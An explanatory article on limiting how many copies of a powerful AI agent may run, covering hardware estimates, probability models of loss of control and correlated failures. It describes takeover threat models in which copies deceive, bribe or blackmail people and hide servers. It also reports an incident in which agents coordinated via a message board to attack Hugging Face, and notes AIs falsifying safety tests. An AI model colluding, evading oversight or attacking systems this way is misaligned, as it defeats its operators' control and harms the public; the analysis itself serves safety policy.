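# Limiting the number of running copies of a powerful AI agent to reduce the risk of losing control

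## What a copy of an AI agent is, and what a limit on copies would count

A copy limit is a proposed safety measure that caps how many instances of a single powerful AI agent may run at once, or how long they may run in total. The argument for it is that a developer with one capable agent can start thousands more on hardware it already owns, and each copy is another chance that the system might escape human control. Whether a limit would help depends a good deal on what it counts, and "the number of AIs" can mean at least five different things.

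### Model, weights, agent, copy

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what should come next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The result depends on the model's weights, a file of learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the long and expensive process that sets those numbers. Inference means running the finished model, which leaves the file unchanged. Anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model at once as their hardware allows, and a duplicate of the file works exactly as well as the original.

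On its own, an AI model only produces text in response to input. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. An agent can search files, test code or send messages this way for hours on a single instruction.

A copy is one running instance of such an agent, with its own task and its own memory of what it has done. Li and Bye (2026) use nearly the same unit, one continuously running session, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI.

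A server holds one set of an AI agent's weights in memory and runs many copies of the agent from it. At each step, the server passes the latest token from every copy through the weights in one batch and gets back one new token for each. It repeats this dozens of times a second. The only thing separate to each copy is its record, which contains its instructions, the files it has read, and the commands it has issued. Starting another copy means opening another record, which changes nothing visible in the server room. The word "copy" is therefore a bit misleading, since it suggests duplicating the whole program, including the weights.

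### How many copies a stock of hardware can run

A rough upper figure comes from dividing the arithmetic the chips can do by the arithmetic one copy needs:

N = (C × u) / (2 × P × s)

Here C is the peak speed of the chips in operations per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice), P is the number of active parameters and s is the speed of each copy in tokens per second. Parameters are the numbers in the weights. P counts only active parameters because many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token. The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token.

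A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ operations a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, background research for a scenario of rapid AI progress, uses chip speeds of 1, 2.5 and 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Assuming the chips reach 40% of these peak speeds, one chip could run 40, 100 or 240 copies, respectively. A server with eight of the slowest chips could run 320.

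Real machines usually fall well short of this, mainly because of memory. Each copy's record must be kept in fast memory as a "KV cache", a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step. Agents rely heavily on this store. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in which cached prompts make up more than 85% of the tokens agents use. Those tokens need little computation, but they still take up memory.

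Suppose, for illustration, that the eight-chip server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the weights fill 600 of them. If each copy carries a record of 100,000 tokens at 50 kilobytes per token, each record takes 5 gigabytes, so the remaining 400 gigabytes hold 80 copies. The server can therefore run at most 80 copies, even though its arithmetic capacity would allow 320. Memory speed can lower that limit further, because the chips must fetch the weights and every record from memory at each step, and their arithmetic units sit idle during the fetch.

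Measurements support this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that replays real coding sessions, with inputs of roughly 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, and raises the number of simultaneous agents step by step. NVIDIA reports that on this test its GB300 system ran 57.5 concurrent agents per chip and its older H200 ran 1.4, both using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second. The H200 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the formula alone would yield 1.4 copies only if the model had almost five trillion active parameters, far more than any openly released model has.

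NVIDIA's figures also put the GB300 at about 41 times the H200, but that ratio depends on the workload. Epoch AI's index assumes a heavier load, in which each request already has 262,000 tokens in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report, puts the GB300 at 8 times the H200 on that index, and adds that the GB300's measured throughput on another model, Kimi K3, was about half what the index predicted. The two estimates for the same pair of chips differ by a factor of about five. Anyone who converts chips into copies should expect errors of that order unless they know the model, the length of its records and the speed it runs at.

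The number of agents that a given amount of computing capacity can run also changes over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computation therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, and a compute limit written in operations would have allowed the number of copies to grow by the same factor.

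### How many run today

The best public count of running agents comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures on its own use of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". The count excludes customers' agents.

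If 30,000 copies ran all month, that makes about 22 million copy-hours, where one copy-hour is one copy running for one hour. Mint also reports that agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000. If both figures cover the same agents, there were around 45 decisions per copy-hour and one blocked decision per thousand copy-hours, which still adds up to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month.

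Newer figures measure things other than running copies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use in dollars at list prices. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62% from September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An outsider cannot convert these amounts into copies without knowing the agents' speed and price, but the increase suggests that a count from August goes out of date quickly. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, from the email-security company Abnormal AI, counts finished runs. That rate would mean about 270 copies running at once if each run lasted five minutes, or more than 3,200 if each lasted an hour.

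OpenAI ran the largest known group of agents on a single task. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the company announced in September that 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

These numbers are small compared with how many agents the hardware could run. Li and Bye start with forecast shipments for 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. They calculate how many GB300-class chips that memory allows and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. This gives an estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, and about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Delays in building data centres could mean these totals are reached later.

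### Five things a limit could count

The number of copies running at once is the easiest count to state, and it is the one Anthropic reports. A rule that used it would have to specify when an idle copy stops counting. Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools to return results, with delays of up to five seconds in Artificial Analysis's test. A waiting copy does no computation, but its record still occupies memory. The same is true of a session left overnight until a human replies.

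A limit could count copy-hours, the number of copies multiplied by the hours each one runs. A thousand copies running for a day and 24,000 running for an hour have the same total, so this is the natural unit if danger grows with total running time. But agents can do different amounts of work in an hour. NVIDIA lists performance tiers from 30 to 300 tokens a second, so a developer could get ten times the activity from the same copy-hours by moving to faster service. Counting tokens would account for this difference, but it would make the copy limit very close to a compute limit.

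A limit could count only copies that can communicate with each other on one task, since ten thousand copies working on one problem are different from ten thousand answering unrelated customers. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says, in interviews summarised by Understanding AI, that the company now gives some of its agents tools for messaging each other and trains them together. But the limit would have to count all agents that can communicate with each other, whatever their assignments, because OpenAI's agents formed teams without anyone prompting them to in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

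A regulator might instead count stored sets of weights. This would measure how many places a thief, or an agent out of its operators' control, could take the weights from. It would show almost nothing about how many copies are running, since a company might run all of its copies from one stored set or none. Ordinary files can be duplicated in seconds, so the count would be hard to trust unless the weights were kept on hardware that can run the model but has no way to read the weights out.

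The last thing a limit could count is the sites where copies run. An inspector can count data centres far more easily than sessions, and each site has staff who can cut the power. But a limit on sites would do little to limit the number of copies, because one site can hold so many. At NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, 30,000 agents would fit on about 520 chips, or eight of its 72-chip racks. That figure is for DeepSeek's model, and Claude may need several times as much hardware, but that would still fit in a single building.

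A schedule that is lower on one of the five counts can be higher on another. Suppose a developer can schedule a large job in two ways. The first runs 8,000 copies round the clock at one data centre, and all of them can exchange messages. The second runs 40,000 copies for two hours a night, when hardware is idle. These copies are spread across four data centres, each of which stores the weights, and they can exchange messages only within groups of 500. The ceilings below are invented.

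| What the limit counts | Ceiling | Round the clock | Two-hour burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 10,000 | 8,000: meets it | 40,000: breaks it |
| Copy-hours per day | 100,000 | 192,000: breaks it | 80,000: meets it |
| Copies able to communicate on one task | 1,000 | 8,000: breaks it | 500: meets it |
| Stored sets of weights | 2 | 1: meets it | 4: breaks it |
| Sites | 2 | 1: meets it | 4: breaks it |

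If a rule set only one of these ceilings, the developer would pick the schedule that meets it. It's hard to say which schedule is safer without first specifying how control might be lost.

### Loss of control, containment and the neighbouring limits

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop or correct it. An agent that deletes the wrong database but then halts on command has made a serious mistake, but its operators have not lost control of it.

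Containment is a narrower idea. It refers to the barriers that keep a system's actions inside a boundary set by its operators, such as a sealed test environment (a "sandbox"), a blocked network connection or a password the agent never receives. Operators can lose containment but keep control if they notice an agent outside its sandbox and shut it down. They can also lose control of an agent that never leaves the systems it has permission to use, if it hides its actions so well that nobody can correct it. A copy limit caps the number of agents that operators must contain and be able to shut down, but does not itself contain agents or shut them down.

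A limit on copies is also separate from rules about who may use an agent and what each copy may do. A developer could admit only a hundred vetted firms but let each run a thousand copies, for a total of 100,000. Or it could open the agent to everyone but cap the total at a thousand running copies, with a queue for other users. Anthropic's monitor limits what copies may do. Mint reports that every action passes through the monitor before execution. Blocking an action leaves the number of agents at 30,000.

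Something like a copy limit already exists for commercial reasons. Companies that sell access to models cap how much each customer can request in a given time, and Abnormal AI notes that it cannot get around such a cap by adding more workers on its own side. A provider could tighten these caps for safety, but they would limit only people who use the model through the provider, not anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them.

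## The probability argument: more copies, more chances of failure

An older version of the argument is about how often people use a dangerous AI, and mentions the number of copies only in passing. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) collects dozens of proposals for "AI boxing", or containment. He expects any box to fail eventually, so he suggests rationing the use of the AI inside it. He calls each use a "tick", which is one answer for an AI that answers questions, one move for a chess program, or one command for a home robot. Every tick carries some chance of a catastrophic error, by which he means a "treacherous turn", when the AI begins to work against its owners and resist correction.

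In Turchin's example, operators put 1,000 questions to an AI that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error on each. The chance that it answers all of them without a fatal error is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Turchin contrasts this with a self-driving car, which should run for about a million hours, or 3.6 billion seconds, between fatal errors. An AI that has to answer only 1,000 questions can be far less reliable than that and still probably never make a fatal error.

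This is a limit on uses. Turchin writes that the total risk also depends on how many boxed systems exist, and that millions of AIs running for many years would break any containment, but he gives no formula for the effect of copies. The arithmetic of repeated chances also applies to copies, though agents operate at a very different scale. At 1 in 10,000 per decision, the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would mean around 100,000 fatal errors. To keep Turchin's 90% chance of avoiding a fatal error over a billion decisions, the chance of one per decision would have to be about 1 in 10 billion. For agents, it is easier to work with the chance that one copy gets out of control over a stated period.

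### The risk from N copies

Call that chance p, and take the period to be a year. One copy gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Suppose the copies fail independently, so that learning of one copy's failure would give no reason to change the odds for any other. Then all N copies get through safely with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one fails is:

Risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

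In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) of NASA derive the same formula for aircraft software that runs repeatedly. When p is small, the result is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), and when Np is well below 1, it is roughly Np.

Nobody has measured p for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. The value used here, 1 in 10,000 per copy-year, only shows how the formula behaves.

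With that value, 100 copies running for a year carry a risk of about 1%. The risk rises to 63% for 10,000 copies and nearly 100% for a million. For the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported, it would be 95%.

How much a limit reduces the risk depends on how many copies would run without it. Suppose each copy has a yearly chance p of failing, and p is 1 in 10,000. Going from 100 copies to 50 halves the yearly risk of a failure, from 1% to 0.5%. Going from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers it from 63% to 39%. Going from a million to 500,000 makes almost no difference, because even half a million copies are almost certain to produce a failure. A limit therefore has to be well below 1/p copies to help much, and to hold the yearly risk at some low level R, it has to be about R/p. If p were 1 in a million, a limit of 10,000 copies would give the same 1% risk that 100 copies carry here.

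The argument doesn't apply to very weak or very strong systems. Turchin thinks an AI of ordinary human ability could run a billion times without any danger to the world, while one with an "IQ" of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. (He admits that IQ is a poor measure here.) p is practically zero for the first and close to one for the second. The number of copies matters only for systems in between, where failure is possible but most copies would run safely.

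### A limit held for longer

A year is an arbitrary period, and a copy that runs for two years has about twice the chance of failing. The natural fix is to replace the number of copies with copy-hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a p of 1 in 10,000 per copy-year is a failure rate of about 1.14 × 10⁻⁸ per copy-hour. Writing r for that rate and H for the total copy-hours:

Risk = 1 − e^(−rH)

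The 22 million copy-hours that 30,000 agents would clock up in a month give a risk of 22%.

This formula gives the same result whether the hours come from many copies or from a long running time. Butler and Finelli illustrate this with a table of test durations for a system that fails about once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

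That weakens the case for a copy limit. Suppose a developer has 10,000 copy-years of work to do. It can run 10,000 copies for one year or 100 copies for a century, and the total risk is 63% either way. A limit lowers the risk in any given year, but if the developer finishes all the work, the limit only spreads the same total risk over a longer time. Turchin concedes something similar about boxes, whose chance of failure grows the longer they are in use.

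Spreading the work over a century can reduce the total risk if people use the time to make the agents safer. If researchers halved p every year, 100 copies would have a 1% chance of failure in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third, for a total of about 2% over the century. The developer that ran all 10,000 copies in the first year had a 63% chance of failure because it did all its work while p was at its highest. The halving is hypothetical, and without progress in safety research the slow schedule would delay the risk but not reduce it. A cap on total copy-hours would reduce the risk even then, because some of the work would never be done.

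### Faults that every copy shares

The argument so far assumes that copies fail independently, which is hard to believe of copies that run from the same weights. Butler and Finelli point out that ordinary software doesn't wear out. Any fault is there from the first day, and the program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't. Failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably.

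All copies of an AI agent share any dangerous tendency that their weights produce. One copy may act on it when another doesn't, because they have different tasks, read different files, and generate text partly at random. To that extent, the copies fail independently. But some failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, would affect all the copies at once.

The shared fault could be in the weights. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "monoculture collapse", in which a single hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation makes every agent fail at once, and rates the danger highest when all of them are instances of one base model. The fault could also be in the sandboxing software. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy searched a public database of software vulnerabilities for common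 sandboxing products. Every major product they examined had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years. If all the copies run inside the same product, any of them can escape through the same vulnerability.

The simplest way to include this is to add a second probability, q, for a shared fault that leads to loss of control in the year however many copies are running. To get through the year, the operators have to avoid the shared fault and also avoid a separate failure in each copy:

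Risk = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^N

If q is 10%, again purely for illustration, the risk is 67% at 10,000 copies and 10.9% at 100. Tightening the limit from 100 to 10 only lowers it to 10.1%, and even a single copy leaves slightly more than 10%. No copy limit can push the risk below q. Once Np is small compared with q, further cuts in the number of copies barely reduce the risk, and it would be better to work on securing the weights or the sandbox.

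The distinction between p and q is less sharp than it looks in the formula. If a rare web page triggers a fault that all copies share, ten thousand copies browsing the web will come across the page much sooner than ten will, so the number of copies still matters. Strictly, q should cover only faults that would cause damage in a deployment of almost any size.

If we know only the chance p that a given copy fails in a year, and not how the copies' failures are related, the chance that at least one of N copies fails can be anywhere from p to Np. It is p if the copies always fail together, and Np if no two ever fail in the same year. For 10,000 copies with a p of 0.01%, the range is 0.01% to 100%. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for three programs that vote on each output, where each program fails about once in a million runs and there are 3,600 runs an hour. If the failures are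 independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

### When nobody knows p

A single figure for p is also more than anyone has. It makes more sense to spread belief over a range of values, and the Beta distribution is the usual choice for an unknown probability. A Beta(1, 9999) distribution has an average of exactly 1 in 10,000, with more weight on values below the average and a long tail of values above it. Averaging the independent formula over this distribution gives a tidy result:

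Risk = N / (N + 9,999)

At 10,000 copies this comes to 50%, not 63%, because the copies share the same unknown p. If p is low, it is low for every copy, and they may well all go the year without failing. If p is high, several will fail, but failures after the first don't add to the chance of at least one.

| Copies running for a year | Fixed p, independent failures | Fixed p plus a 10% shared fault | Uncertain p |
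|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 66.9% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.0% |

Uncertainty about p hardly matters when there are few copies, because the risk is then about N times the average p whatever the shape of the distribution. When there are many copies, it changes the advice. Cutting a million copies to 100,000 would be pointless if p were fixed, but if p is uncertain, the cut lowers the risk from 99% to 91%, which is still terrible but some improvement.

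More lopsided beliefs have a larger effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that p is 1 in 1,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and the risk from 100 copies is still about 1%. But the risk from 10,000 copies is now about 10%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above that. Many disagreements about AI risk have roughly this form, with the system either safe or unsafe. Someone who sees the risk this way should expect a copy limit to help less at large numbers than the independent formula implies.

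After 10,000 copy-years without a failure, the average of the Beta distribution drops to about 1 in 20,000. If a developer starts with few copies and adds more as the failure-free record grows, the estimated risk per copy will therefore be lower at each step, provided the earlier copies ran under the same conditions the later ones will meet.

### What experiments on independent programs found

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

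Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

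Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, puts the number expected if failures were independent at 127. Knight and Leveson's own test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at 99% confidence. About half of the faults they found involved more than one version. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

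The result has held up when AI systems write the code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to a range of AI coding agents and got 48 versions that passed the entry test. Versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's agent or a different programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

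Those versions each came from a different setup, though, and copies of one agent are more alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case by drawing repeated samples from the same model. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, then measured the benefit of voting as a share of what it would be if the versions failed independently. The share was 44% for versions from different models. For versions from a single model, it was 27% with three versions and 24% with five. Failures were also more correlated on edge cases, inputs at the extremes of what a problem allows. That's worrying because rare failures like loss of control seem more likely to come from strange situations than from routine ones.

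The pattern looks similar outside programming. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents built on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different providers may help less than hoped, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models pick the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

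These numbers do not translate directly into a copy limit. The experiments gave every program or agent the same inputs, whereas copies at work mostly get different ones, so two copies with the same fault need not fail at the same moment. The failures were also all wrong answers, and none involved a program that its operators could not stop. Knight and Leveson say that their result is conditional on the one application they used and may not extend to others. Still, the experiments show that even people working separately produce shared faults, which makes it very hard to argue that copies running from identical weights are free of them.

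The experiments concern voting systems, which break when most of their versions fail together, so correlation makes them less reliable. The argument for a copy limit concerns whether any copy fails at all, and correlation makes that less likely. The counts in Knight and Leveson's tables add up to about 16,500 cases out of a million in which at least one version failed. Had the same versions failed independently, the figure would have been about 18,800, but there would have been only a tenth as many cases with several failures. For AI copies, the same pattern would mean a somewhat smaller chance of any failure than the independent formula gives, and a much larger chance that a failure involves many copies at once.

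### If operators can survive the first failure

Whether a limit helps against shared faults depends on what happens after the first copy fails. If the operators cannot recover from even one escaped copy, the limit does not reduce q. If they can survive the first failure and they notice it, they can shut down the remaining copies, and the limit can help by capping how many fail before the shutdown.

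Suppose that an ordinary-looking kind of document triggers a fault shared by all the copies, and that each copy has a 1% chance per hour of opening one. After the first failure, the operators need five hours to work out what happened and stop all the copies. With 100 copies, the first failure comes after about an hour, and about five more copies fail before the shutdown. With 10,000 copies, the first failure comes after about 36 seconds, and about 490 more follow. Running a hundred times as many copies therefore leads to about a hundred times as many failures, even though the operators respond equally fast.

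By the same calculation, operators of 10,000 copies could also keep further failures down to five by reacting in three minutes instead of five hours. If an automatic monitor can reliably react that fast, it achieves as much as a hundredfold cut in the number of copies, without giving up any of the work. The limit is more valuable where people have to investigate before they are willing to shut the copies down.

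Older safety systems rely heavily on noticing a failure in time. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew landed using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system has to identify the faulty program, because both have a safe state to fall back on. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is to halt every copy, which is safe only if nothing important depends on them at that moment.

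Turchin hopes to catch an AI that decides to deceive in the same way that nuclear reactors stop a runaway reaction, where detectors pick up a rise in neutrons and trigger the control rods. The AI cannot hide its decision to deceive until it has made that decision, so the thought should be visible for a moment, though he grants that this could be as short as a millisecond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that whether correlated errors stay local depends on how the deployments interact and on which safeguards keep working.

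Poor detection considerably weakens the case for a limit. If a monitor catches one failure in ten, nine failed copies will on average go undetected before it catches one, whether the fleet has 1,000 copies or 100,000. The smaller fleet just takes longer to reach that point. A limit reduces only the failures that come after the first alarm. If the monitor cannot detect this particular fault, it will miss every copy that has it, and there may be no alarm at all. This reasoning also treats the failed copies as separate problems, and the numbers would change if copies helped one another escape or reported one another.

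### Why testing cannot replace a limit

If developers could show that p is tiny, nobody would need to limit the number of copies, but showing this takes a lot of evidence. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. This is because, if p were 1 in 10,000, the probability of n trials without a failure would be 0.9999^n, which drops below 5% at about n = 30,000. In general, the number of failure-free trials required is about 3 divided by the upper limit being claimed for p. If one failure occurs, the requirement in this example rises to about 47,000 trials.

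Since p is a chance per copy-year, each trial is one copy running for a year. A company with 30,000 agents could complete the test in a year. But if p were 1 in 10,000, the test would have a 95% chance of causing the loss of control it was meant to rule out.

The amount of testing needed grows with the planned deployment. To show that N copies can run for a year with a total risk below 1%, testers have to show that p, the yearly risk per copy, is below 0.01/N, which takes about 300 × N copy-years without a failure. For 10,000 copies, this means three million copy-years. A limit of 100 copies reduces it to 30,000, but 100 copies would still take 300 years to complete that much testing.

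Shorter tests are much weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. All of Knight and Leveson's versions had passed 200 tests before the experiment began. Passing 200 tests shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, and even the worst version, which then failed 9,656 times in a million, was well under that limit. A program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

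Fixing faults as they appear does little to solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs that researchers had tested and repaired step by step, continuing the trend until each program reached the reliability an aircraft needs. Even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation, finding just the last fault would have taken 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

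Testers can save time by skipping routine situations. Knight and Leveson tested their programs only on unusual radar events, and estimated that a million of them were equivalent to about twenty years of real use. This works when people know what an unusual event looks like, but no one has a list of the situations that matter for an AI agent on the open internet.

Trials without a failure are even weaker evidence of safety if the agent can tell that it is being tested. Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe AI to have a motive to falsify its tests so that researchers believe it is safe. They see containment as a way to make testing possible, not as a long-term solution. But a container strong enough to make a failure harmless also makes the test unlike real deployment, and an agent that behaves well inside it might not behave well outside.

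Running more trials of the same model is also a poor way to measure q. Testing 30,000 copies with the same weights in the same sandbox amounts to 30,000 tests for faults that strike copies separately, but closer to one test for a fault in the weights. If the tests never include the condition that triggers that fault, every copy will pass and still have the fault when deployed.

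## When copies act together: greater power, mutual policing and thinner oversight

The risk depends both on the chance that some copy gets out of control and on how much damage the copies can do afterwards. A million runaway copies working together might be impossible to stop, even if one alone might be just a nuisance. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes.

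### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky thinks AI takeover is a danger even without a machine far more intelligent than any human, which many accounts of a takeover assume. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do. In the essay, he considers what would happen if its copies coordinated against humanity for whatever reason, but he doesn't argue that they would.

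He bases his estimate of their number on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the staff of Google. If the developer's hardware had finished the training in 100 days, it could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

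The copies then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research that lets each chip run more of them. People could still switch off the servers, so the copies need some that nobody will switch off. Karnofsky suggests they might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers look busy with ordinary work. From such a base, they could build up weapons and human allies until they could overpower everyone else.

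The step about safe servers is the weakest, because operators can still turn off a huge population of copies if it runs in known data centres. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the copies, but he expects a large population to find some way round it. He gives examples of how it might do so, but no evidence that they would work. He also expects warning signs but doubts they would help much, since people in revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

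### Later estimates of the number

Karnofsky's assumption about training still looks reasonable. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends a projection by Epoch AI and finds that the largest possible training run would pass 10³⁰ operations in 2034, two years before the date he used.

The same essay says Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4. He estimated that its training hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected about 3 million copies for GPT-5.

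When GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that the company could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. A "digital worker" is enough computing to match one person's daily output on tasks the model can do, not a single running copy. The estimate depends heavily on how one measures a day's output. Counting the tokens in human thought gives 80 million workers, while counting the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as some older estimates did, gives only about 100,000.

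The October 2025 estimate was also soon out of date. It assumed that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million by the end of that year. With that figure, the same method would give nearly 11 million workers.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all the world's NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips together could serve the open model Kimi K2.6 at 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million copies, with agents that have long records near the bottom of the range. Capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, so even the lower figure would pass Karnofsky's 300 million around the middle of 2028. His number is too high for any one company today, but it looks plausible for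 the world's hardware within a few years.

Some forecasts predict fewer copies running much faster. *AI 2027* forecasts that a leading company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as 50 million at human speed.

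### A threshold for joint action

The estimates say how many copies could exist, but a limit has to be set by how many are dangerous. Suppose that some harm needs at least k copies working together. Let j be the chance that the copies combine against their operators in a year, if there are enough of them, and let p again be the yearly chance that a single copy gets out of control. For N copies, treating these as independent:

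Risk with fewer than k copies = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Risk with k copies or more = 1 − (1 − j)(1 − p)^N

In an invented example, each copy has a 1 in a million chance (p) of causing a loss of control on its own, and there is a 5% chance (j) that copies cause one by acting together, which takes at least 1,000 copies (k). With 10,000 copies, the total risk is 5.9%. Cutting the number to 2,000 lowers the risk only to 5.2%, because 2,000 copies are still enough to act together. Cutting it to 900 lowers the risk to 0.09%, all of it from copies that fail separately. A limit does almost nothing against joint action unless it is below 1,000, but even a limit just below 1,000 removes that risk completely.

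The risk depends on how many copies actually join in. If only one in ten would, a fleet needs 10,000 copies to supply 1,000 conspirators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives some idea of the proportions in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, which is at most a few percent of the total. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part. Most agents stayed out because they never found the others, so limiting how many copies could communicate might have worked as well as limiting the total, if the isolation had held.

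Nobody knows what k is, but the same investigation suggests that it can be greater than one, since the group reached goals that its members probably could not have reached alone. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. A lone agent can't easily do this, because it has no one to pass the result to. Still, the attack may not have needed 700 agents, and perhaps a few dozen would have been enough. One agent found the working credentials and, a day later, the weakness that let the group in, and another first gained control of Hugging Face's servers.

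k will fall as agents improve. If one new copy can do the work of ten old ones, a job that needed 1,000 copies will need only 100. Suppose k is 10,000 today and halves every year. A limit of 1,000 copies would stop protecting anyone after a little more than three years, even if nobody broke it. Regulators would have to tighten the limit with each better model, just when customers most wanted to use it. Tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that an agent that can copy itself could reach k on its own.

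### Could the other copies stop a rogue?

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies side with one another. If they sided with their operators instead, each extra copy would be an extra guard, and limiting the number of copies would increase the risk of losing control. The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* presents a small mathematical model of when this would be true.

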